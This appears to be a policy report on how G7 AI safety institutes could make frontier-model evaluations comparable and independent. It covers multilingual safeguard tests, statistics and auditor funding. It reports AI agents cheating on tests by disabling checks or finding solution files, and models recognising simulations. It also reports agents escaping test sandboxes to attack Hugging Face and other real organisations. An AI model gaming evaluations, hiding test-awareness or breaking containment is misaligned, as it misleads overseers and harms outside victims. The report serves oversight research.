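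Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, with results within about 10–15% of the English ones. They were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest on intellectual property. In Malay, Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. Institutes running the same software can therefore report different results if their markers disagree about whether such an answer counts as a refusal.

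The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest the Network had run. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not do real damage.

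Some tasks were harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others had a malicious instruction hidden in a file that the agent needed to read for an innocent job. A third group contained an accidental danger, such as a password in one of the tweets the agent had to post. Averaged across languages, the larger of the two models passed about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one about 23%.

A pass did not always mean that a model was careful. Canada's team found that the smaller model did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English on leaks of sensitive information. The team reviewed the agents' actions and concluded that they often failed to carry out the harmful instruction in Farsi because they were worse at using the tools in that language. It expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. A government that saw only the pass rate would have concluded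 that the model was safer in Farsi. France's team also found the overall pass rate extremely difficult to interpret and wanted separate figures for each kind of task.

UK AISI led the other strand, on hacking. It worked with the EU AI Office and Australia to test two open models on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from an easier one, InterCode. The models normally had ten attempts at each task, and the institutes changed one setting at a time to see its effect.

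Many settings made little difference. Rewording the instructions had no significant effect, and neither did removing a single tool, because the agents found simple workarounds. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most. The better model solved about two-thirds of the InterCode tasks but only about a tenth of those in Cybench, so "a 67% success rate at hacking" would mean little to anyone who did not know which tasks the model attempted.

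The result on token limits should not reassure a G7 institute with a small budget, because Claude Opus 4.6 went much further in UK AISI's simulated attack when it had more tokens. This suggests that newer models can make better use of extra tokens on long tasks. Seah and colleagues recommend first trying several limits on a comparable model, then setting the limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping.

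### Where the institutes disagreed

These exercises were not designed to show whether different institutes would get the same result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) coded every member's role and found that the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools each time. When Singapore runs a test in ten languages, Japan's figures are comparable with Kenya's because one team produced both, but they don't show what Japan would have found by itself.

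Some members did run their own tests. Japan and Australia repeated part of the second exercise with slightly different hosting arrangements. In the third, France tried another model and a different set of instructions for the AI judge, while Korea varied the temperature and model size. Three institutes ran models in the hacking strand, but the report presents those results by model and setting rather than by institute. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in any of the exercises. The United States was absent from the third exercise, although the institutes used CAISI's version of Cybench.

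Disagreements appeared even though one team ran most of the tests. Canada's section of the third report gives the larger model a pass rate of 57.1% in English, while France's section gives it 60%. The report does not explain the difference. The French team may have left out tasks that nobody could classify. Removing eight such tasks from the 156 would raise the pass rate from 57% to 60%.

The people marking the agents' behaviour also disagreed. Some thought an agent should be able to send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and others saw that as a leak. Some markers forced every case into pass or fail, while others more readily chose "not applicable". Seah and colleagues concluded that institutes should agree on the criteria for ambiguous tasks before they start.

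An AI judge given the same instructions everywhere may not mark equally well in every language. Of two AI judges tested, one disagreed with the human markers in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Disagreements were most frequent in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were generally more lenient than people, except in Mandarin Chinese, where both were stricter. If a G7 scheme used a single AI judge, a model might look safer in one language than another simply because the judge was more lenient in that language. Each country would need people to check a sample of the marking in its own language.

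Faults in the tests also affected the results. The instructions for one InterCode task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, a network fault stopped the agents from downloading a file, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. If one institute corrected the file name and another did not, they would get different scores from the same model on what they believed was the same test.

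The report's detailed results show that higher temperatures hurt Model E's performance and had little effect on Model F's. The key findings at the end reverse this. The detailed version is probably correct, since both the statistical analysis and the raw success rates support it, so officials who read only the key findings would probably be misled.

### Three out of ten and six out of ten

When institutes run a test only a few times, their results can appear to disagree purely by chance. UK AISI ran two versions of Claude Mythos Preview through its 32-step attack. The earlier version finished three of its ten attempts, and a later one finished six. If two institutes had reported these figures for a single model, one government would hear that the model succeeds 30% of the time and the other would hear 60%, and each might suspect the other's institute of making a mistake.

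A 95% confidence interval shows how little ten attempts can establish. The Wilson method suits small samples. For a success rate p in n attempts, with z = 1.96, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For three successes in ten, this gives a range of about 11% to 60%, and for six in ten, about 31% to 83%. The ranges overlap, so a true success rate of 45% would fit both results.

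Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least this large if the institutes' methods made no difference. The nine successes could be distributed among the 20 attempts in 167,960 ways. In 62,120 of them, one institute gets at least three more successes than the other, so the probability, or p-value, is about 0.37. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference significant.

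Ten attempts each are too few to show whether the two institutes agree. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, each institute would need about 42 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take 4.2 billion tokens per institute. Detecting a difference between 30% and 40% would take about 356 attempts each, which few institutes could afford on a test this long.

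Institutes can make their results more informative by reporting how many steps the model completed in each attempt. A model that reaches step 31 is a much more capable attacker than one that stops at step 3, even though both fail to finish. If each institute published these counts, others could compare how far models got as well as how often they finished.

The simulated attack uses a single network, so forty-two attempts would give a better estimate of how the model does on that network but would be little guide to how it would do on another. The joint hacking tests had the advantage of many different tasks. The uncertainty in their results fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off, so ten attempts were hardly better than five. An institute with a limited budget would often learn more by adding a second network than by running many more attempts on the first.

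The same caution applies to the language results. The larger model's pass rate in the third exercise was 57.1% in English and 47.4% in Farsi, based on one run of 156 tasks in each language. If these were independent samples, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 21 percentage points, so chance could explain the gap. But the tasks were translations of one another, so comparing the results task by task might give a firmer answer.

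### How to count a cheat

A scoring rule can change a result far more than chance does. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026, it estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated.

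Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks without cheating, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. It scores 40% if evaluators count the cheats as failures, 57% if they exclude them (40 of 70), and 70% if they count them as successes. The effect can be much larger on a time horizon, because evaluators have to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate falls to half. If the model cheats mainly on the longest tasks, the rule for counting cheats largely determines that estimate. Two institutes that use different rules could therefore still disagree however many times they repeated the test.

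The Network's guidance describes several ways a model can cheat, such as searching online for the answers, disabling a check that its work failed to pass, or finding a solution file left in the test environment. The guidance recommends cutting off the internet where the test doesn't need it and scanning the records for cheating. It does not specify how to score an attempt when evaluators find cheating.

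The right rule for scoring cheated attempts may depend on what the test measures. If a test measures whether a model can write reliable software, a copied answer should count as a failure. In a hacking test, finding an unintended way in might be the skill that evaluators are worried about. A G7 scheme should therefore require institutes to report the number of cheated attempts and the score under each rule. Other governments might badly underestimate the model if an institute reported only 11.3 hours, or mistake cheating for skill if it reported only 270.

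### Tests that are too easy, and models that notice them

Institutes can get the same results and still learn little if their test doesn't distinguish between models. A test is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. If seven institutes gave a new model the same saturated test and all reported 98%, their results would be consistent but wouldn't show whether the model was more dangerous than its predecessor. A test can also be too hard to separate models. In the joint exercise, the two models solved about 10% and 8% of Cybench, so the test barely distinguished between them.

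The obvious remedy is to replace a saturated test with a harder one, but new models are then difficult to compare with old ones, because a fall from 98% to 40% might reflect only the harder test. Institutes could run both tests on a few models during the changeover. They would also have to switch at the same time, or one country would report results from the old test while its partners used the new one.

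Models can also score well because they saw the questions during training. Institutes reduce this risk by keeping the questions private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes an American programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. But sharing a private test with six other governments creates more opportunities for a leak. The G7's institutes could share one set of questions and each keep a smaller set to itself. If a model did much better on the shared questions than on private ones of similar difficulty, the institutes would have reason to suspect a leak.

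In the third joint exercise, Seah and colleagues also noticed cases in which models appeared aware that they were in a simulation, at least two in English for the larger model and five for the smaller one. One agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, then cautioned that people should use such simulations responsibly. This behaviour is hard to score because the agent did what a criminal would have wanted, but might have refused if it had believed the application was real.

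These were only the cases in which a model's output showed that it had recognised the test. As the Network warns, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers have no settled way to measure how often this happens. In a G7 scheme, two institutes could run the same test in environments that differ in how real they look, and the model might behave well in one and badly in the other. Sharing one environment would remove this disagreement, but if the model could tell that the environment was fake, all the institutes would make the same mistake and their agreement would give governments false confidence. At least one institute should therefore build its own environment for any behaviour test that matters to a decision.

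### What chemical testing has that AI testing lacks

Governments have solved a similar problem for chemicals. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, which dates from 1981, a safety test done properly in one participating country counts as evidence in all the others. A company that has tested a pesticide in Germany does not have to repeat the test for the Japanese authorities, which saves money and laboratory animals. Each country still makes its own decision based on the data, so Japan can accept the German results and still ban the pesticide.

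That distinction would suit the G7. The United States is unlikely to let a British institute decide whether an American model is safe to release, and Britain is unlikely to give an American institute that power over a British model. Each government might be more willing to accept another's test results if it kept the right to set its own capability thresholds.

The chemicals system relies on common test guidelines, which specify in detail how a laboratory should carry out a particular test, such as how to choose the doses and what to measure. The Network's guidance is much more general. It covers how to run an automated test well, but does not define a test for hacking or biological weapons that every institute would run in the same way. AI evaluation partly has common guidelines this detailed for simple question-and-answer tests, but has hardly any for tests of agents, safeguards and behaviour.

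The laboratories must also follow the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice, and national authorities inspect the laboratories for compliance. A regulator in Tokyo can trust a German laboratory it has never visited because a German inspector has checked how the laboratory works and keeps its records. No comparable system of inspection covers the organisations that test frontier models, although the Network's advice on logs and version numbers would give inspectors something to check.

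A chemical is also the same substance in a Canadian laboratory as in an Italian one, and a laboratory can confirm a sample's purity. Open-weight models come close, since two institutes can verify that they have downloaded identical files. With a closed model, they have to trust the developer to give them both the same version and run it the same way. The model may also be out of date within months, whereas data on a chemical can remain useful for decades.

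Finally, participating governments must accept one another's data. The G7 has no such agreement on AI, and its informal commitments could not create a binding one. AI developers also have less to gain from mutual acceptance than chemical companies, which want it because the law in many countries requires them to provide safety data. Most frontier testing is voluntary, so a developer that wants to avoid seven tests can agree to fewer.

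AI evaluation is therefore not ready for a general system of mutual acceptance. The G7 could prepare for a limited one by checking whether its institutes get the same results. Before the OECD adopts a new chemical test, several laboratories usually try it on the same substances and compare their findings. The G7's institutes could do this with an open-weight model, which they can test without any developer's permission. UK AISI, CAISI, INESIA and their Japanese, Canadian and German counterparts would each run the same automated test without seeing the others' results, then exchange their full logs. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025, so even this fairly inexpensive comparison would be new.

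If the institutes' results matched closely, governments could start accepting one another's results for that test. If not, the institutes could probably find the reason in the logs, then correct the instructions and repeat the test. They could then move on to a simple agent test, where the joint exercises suggest agreement will be harder to reach.

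## Who pays evaluators, and who checks them

Taxpayers fund the public institutes, so a developer can't cut their budgets after a bad report. Non-profits and private firms are in a weaker position because they test on terms the developer sets, sometimes for the developer's money, and need its goodwill to get access to the next model. Even an evaluator that would never falsify a result might accept a narrower test than it wanted or soften its findings. The public institutes are too small to do all the testing in a G7 system, so governments have to decide how much dependence on developers they can accept.

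### How evaluators come to depend on developers

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got only four, according to a disclosure that NPR reported in September 2026. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. He expected the time pressure to get worse.

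SecureBio could have refused, but OpenAI could then have released the model without SecureBio's test and invited someone else next time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Brundage and colleagues write that assessors may avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. They infer this from assessors' incentives, and a softened finding would be hard to prove because outsiders rarely see drafts.

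Some evaluators also depend on developers for money. On 18 September Anthropic said it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt its AI tools. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict of interest.

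The researchers who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter the same day wanted to bar developers from owning or governing an evaluator, having other significant business with it, or making any payment depend on its findings. Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools, so it fails the condition on other business unless that work counts as insignificant.

Anthropic said that it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that no standards for such work existed yet. But ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers, which should make it less dependent on Anthropic.

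METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to fund its work at Anthropic itself. But it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees.

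David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others have attacked evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors have funded much AI safety work. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces such links among the forum's members, which now number twelve. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce.

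None of this shows that any evaluator got a result wrong. But it matters to a government that wants a second opinion, because if METR and Transluce share people and donors, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected evaluators.

### Who controls the text

In September Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. One of the two said that by 8 October Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have changed. A week later METR announced terms that let it publish without approval, which suggests that Anthropic's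 position had changed.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information, does not seek to approve whole reports, and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

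Anthropic's rule would be awkward for the G7, which needs more evaluators. A new German or Italian organisation would start with the least freedom to publish. Governments would have the most reason to want its unedited findings at that stage, because they would still be learning whether its work was good.

Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from interviews at OpenAI, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

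### Why developers want control

Developers worry most that an embedded evaluator will learn how a company trains its models and take that knowledge to a competitor. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a bar would protect secrets, but it would also make it harder for an evaluator to compare developers and could leave a small evaluator relying on a single client.

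Security is a stronger reason to check evaluators, since they sometimes work with models whose safeguards are switched off. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to show, before they receive such models, that they can protect them, and governments have good reason to want the same.

The forum also says that evaluators' methods vary in quality. A careless biology test could stop the release of a harmless model or, worse, clear a dangerous one. Somebody has to check evaluators' competence, but it doesn't have to be the company under test. The forum even suggests that a developer's own staff could carry out open-ended assessments if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. Brundage and colleagues do not accept in-house auditors as independent, and governments shouldn't either, because the developer still decides their pay and promotion.

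Evidence that a model is dangerous is sometimes also a trade secret. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model is dangerous because a new training method made it much better at hacking. The method is a trade secret, but if the company redacts it, readers can't judge the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want an arbitrator or a standards body to settle disputes over redactions, which at present the developer usually decides.

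### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how far other people can rely on an audit's conclusion. The level depends on what the auditors were allowed to see, how long they had, how independent they were, and how much they checked for themselves. The separate access levels, AL1 to AL3, cover only what an evaluator is allowed to see.

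| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can examine | Rough cost | Earliest feasible date, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through prompts and replies, plus some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Several systems in more depth, safety and governance records, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
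| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inside of every model, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus checks on the computer hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they cannot test. They could discover that a model readily writes working attack code, but probably not that the company had a second, more dangerous model it hadn't mentioned.

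At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and compare its written policies with what staff say happens. They also check that the model they examined is the one the company sells. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. The auditors still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them and that the parts they examined are typical of the rest.

Auditors at AAL-3 should catch most deliberate concealment. They would follow major decisions as the company made them and track its computing use to find undisclosed training runs. AAL-4 is meant for a company that will cheat whenever it can. Several separate teams would inspect the company, and some would take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues had arms control partly in mind, including possible agreements between the United States and China. G7 members are allies, so they would seldom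 need AAL-4 when testing one another's companies.

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits to reach it. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

The embedded programmes that began in the autumn may have raised the highest assurance level reached so far, though nobody seems to have rated them. METR's work at Anthropic could come close to AAL-2 if its team stays for months and checks claims against direct evidence. It could not reach AAL-3, because Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are nearer to AAL-1.

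### Whether enough auditors exist for the higher levels

The obvious objection is that hardly anybody could carry out audits at the higher levels. On a strict reading nobody can, because AAL-2 requires accredited auditors, and in January 2026 an accreditation programme was still only a recommendation by Brundage and colleagues. They concede that AAL-3 looks very difficult today and that AAL-4 looks infeasible.

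A shortage of experts is a bigger obstacle than money. At the estimated price, AAL-2 audits of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would cost a little over $3 million, which even CAISI could cover from its annual budget of $10 million. Stricter rules on independence would make the shortage of experts worse. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and has worked on AI evaluation for the government, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise has probably crossed paths with the companies during their career.

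Limits on income from one client would be hard for evaluators to meet. In other fields, an auditor's independence typically comes into doubt when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An evaluator would need at least seven clients to stay within a 15% limit and at least ten for a 10% limit, but not that many frontier developers are willing to pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that evaluators could also take work from other kinds of company. They would also let people who recently left a developer do narrow technical jobs in an audit that someone else leads.

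These compromises make AAL-2 plausible for a few companies, but not AAL-3, which requires several accredited organisations to work on one developer for years. AAL-3 also requires funding from a source other than the developer, so Accenture's present contract with Anthropic would not qualify, however much its staff were allowed to see. If the G7 required AAL-3 now, the result would be either no audits or bad ones labelled AAL-3.

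### What the boiler inspectors had that AI evaluators lack

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several others. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the German inspection bodies that now check cars and medical devices. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls for similar institutions for AI before a comparable accident happens.

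The history shows that an industry can pay for inspectors whom the public comes to trust. But the boiler association also insured what it inspected, so it presumably lost money if it passed a faulty boiler. AI evaluators have no such stake in being right. Insurers might give them one, but some are trying to exclude harm from AI altogether. Koivula and Tlaie also admit that global risks are much harder to insure than local ones. The boiler inspectors had an easier job too, since a qualified technician could have spotted the fault in the brewery's boiler, while AI evaluators often can't tell how a model will behave outside the test.

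Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would both choose the assessors and pay them. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution Koivula and Tlaie estimate at $10–50 million. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, even the smallest contribution would pay for up to ten AAL-2 audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

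The fund would break the financial tie between a developer and its evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie cite the case of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. But the fund has two weaknesses. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to convene the fund's founding members and provide the first money, so the developers' association would help design the body that inspects its members. Contributions would also depend on capital spending, which may be low at a company that rents its computers. G7 governments could correct both weaknesses by approving the fund's rules and basing contributions on all spending on computing.

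### Fees through a public body

A regulator could instead collect a fee from each developer and use it to pay the evaluators. Developers could not stop paying after an unwelcome report, as they could with a voluntary fund. National governments or the EU would have to collect the fee, probably under new laws. If the fee depended on where a developer has its headquarters, nearly all the money would go to the US government. Charging developers in each country where they sell a model would spread the money more evenly.

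Public funding makes evaluators dependent on government instead, and a government that is proud of its national AI company may not welcome a harsh report about it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. They don't recommend a particular way of paying auditors, because they found little evidence about how well the alternatives work, but they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026.

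### Who assigns the evaluator

Changing who pays does not help much if the developer still picks the evaluator. An evaluator that earns nothing from OpenAI may still want OpenAI to invite it back. If a public institute or a fund picked the evaluator instead, the evaluator would no longer risk losing its next job by writing a critical report.

Developers would reasonably want some protection, so they could have the right to reject an evaluator for a stated reason, such as recent work for a competitor or a poor security record. The body making the assignment would decide whether the reason was good enough. The system would work less well in fields with very few specialists, because if only two organisations could run a difficult biology test, a developer could choose its evaluator by rejecting the other one.

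Developers also need to agree to assignment in advance, because otherwise a company that dislikes its assigned evaluator can refuse to give anyone access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without a good reason. The G7 could adopt that rule without a new law by having the public institutes state in their reports which evaluators a company turned away and why.

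### Accreditation, and someone to check the accreditors

Accreditation would address the developers' complaint about uneven quality. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further certificates in subjects such as biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work, which would help train them.

One proposal is to put an oversight body above the auditors, similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The United States created that board after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The AI body could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access, and could withdraw accreditation from auditors that did poor work. Several governments would appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

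An accreditor needs standards to judge applicants against, and the Network's common guidance does not cover the most important tests. An early scheme could therefore check only an organisation's security, record-keeping, staff qualifications and conflicts of interest. This would screen out some unsuitable applicants, but it would not show that an evaluator can find out how dangerous a model is.

Accredited evaluators might also need legal protection. Most are far smaller than the companies they assess, and a developer whose share price fell after a critical report could sue. Fear of being sued might lead evaluators to avoid the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting evaluators who test in good faith and follow recognised practice, but they warn against leaving nobody liable when something goes wrong.

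### Disclosure and rotation

Disclosure takes little effort and has already helped. When SecureBio answered the questions in AEF-1, it publicly disclosed that it had only four business days with Astra, so a government reading its report can give the result less weight.

Bak-Coleman (2026), however, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 misses recent employment and pending job offers, is lenient about ties to family and friends, and lets donors leave their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluator. Their father is an investor in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

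The story is contrived, but people do move between these organisations, and donors invest in AI. The forum could close most of the gaps by adding questions and requiring a waiting period before evaluators take jobs at companies they have assessed. Disclosure can't do much about evaluators' hope of future access, which Bak-Coleman also raises, because nearly all of them would have to disclose it.

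Rotation would limit how long an evaluator works with one company. Koivula and Tlaie note that companies listed in the United Kingdom already have to change auditors after a set period. A new evaluator would be less attached to the company's staff and might question things its predecessor had stopped noticing. It would also need months to learn how the company works, and there may be no suitable replacement. If METR had to leave Anthropic after three years, few other organisations could take over measuring how well models work on their own. Keeping the evaluator but replacing the people who lead its work would lose less knowledge.

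Of these remedies, assignment would do the most to remove the pressure on evaluators, because it affects both present fees and future invitations, but it is also the remedy developers are most likely to resist. Disclosure is the easiest to start with, since several evaluators already follow AEF-1.

### State laws and the White House Accord

NPR reported in September 2026 that no law yet required outside evaluations or specified how extensive they should be. Illinois SB 315 provides for independent annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit suits company practices that change slowly, such as who can approve a release and how staff report problems. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviewing these annually or half-yearly, with extra reviews after major releases and incidents. A developer may launch several models between annual audits, so governments would still need tests before release.

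California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors. A register makes auditors easier to find, but it can make a weak auditor look officially approved unless somebody checks auditors before they join.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 covers more of the industry but is voluntary. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions. They also promised to use an independent auditor or evaluator, but the promise, as quoted in the press, does not define "independent". Anthropic could presumably use either Accenture or METR to meet it, although the two have very different financial ties to the company.

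### A G7 list of recognised evaluators

A shared list could supply the missing definition. The seven governments would agree on conditions for joining the list, and each member's public institute would check the applicants based in its country. The other members would accept its judgement unless they had a specific objection. This would need no G7 staff. If the United States stayed out, another member's institute could check American applicants such as METR and SecureBio.

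A reasonable minimum would be the three conditions in the forum's letter, proof of good security and full answers to AEF-1. On the published facts, METR would probably meet the three conditions and Accenture probably would not, at least for work on Anthropic. Accenture might still be independent enough to assess a developer with which it had no other business. The list should therefore record which subjects each organisation can test and which companies it should not assess, rather than a general approval.

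Companies that signed the Accord could promise to choose evaluators from the list. Illinois could accept a listing as evidence that an auditor is independent when its audits begin, and governments could use California's register to find applicants. In Europe, the list would make it harder for a developer to claim that it could not find a qualified evaluator. None of these authorities has to use a G7 list, so its influence would depend on whether they found it useful.

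The seven governments could also use the list of evaluators when they buy AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. If all seven required a report from a listed evaluator, a developer that wanted those contracts would have to arrange one. The requirement would not affect companies that don't sell to governments.

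Developers would still choose among the listed evaluators, and they might favour the most lenient. The public institute in the developer's home country should choose the evaluator for models that seem much more capable than their predecessors. The list could begin with organisations that already publish AEF-1 disclosures. Each listing could last one year, and an institute would repeat one of the organisation's tests before renewing the listing.

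## Keeping dangerous tests contained

Even a competent, independent evaluator can do damage. In 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people during tests by OpenAI, a private contractor and UK AISI. In most cases the victims had not noticed, or learned who was responsible only days later. A G7 system that ran more tests of this kind would need rules for containing them.

### Why a test can do harm

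In a cyber test, a model tries to break into a system, usually with its safeguards off and an attacker's tools available. Some evaluators also connect the model to the internet. Irregular, a contractor that builds simulated networks for several developers, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access is sometimes essential because real attackers rely on it.

Evaluators also make their fictional targets look real, so a model that strays outside the simulation may not detect that it has left and may carry on with its task against other people's real computers.

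Most evaluations carry much less of this risk. A written virology test must be kept secret, but a model that can only answer questions can't attack anyone. Strict containment matters mainly for agents, which can act through software tools.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the most serious case, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but the agents found a way out through supporting software and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

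OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a run of the same test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the people on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but the leaders handling the response did not realise that the agents had been communicating with one another.

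Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data had been affected. OpenAI's staff found evidence that their own models were involved only after another internal alert, on 19 July. They told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company believes the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve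 restarting it.

The test contributed to the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that could not solve a task legitimately kept looking for other ways to pass.

### One contractor, several developers

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins at real organisations, the earliest in April. All three involved test environments that Irregular provided. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

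In the worst case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Another model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A third broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day the search began, and had found all three cases by the next day. It notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not detected anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July. Anthropic promised to monitor test records more closely and check its contractors more strictly. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists a temporary halt in AI training among the consequences.

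Other developers had used the same contractor. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet and broken into a real website. OpenAI made this public on 4 August. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that Meta had reported a similar case and that Irregular had not said how many incidents there were in total.

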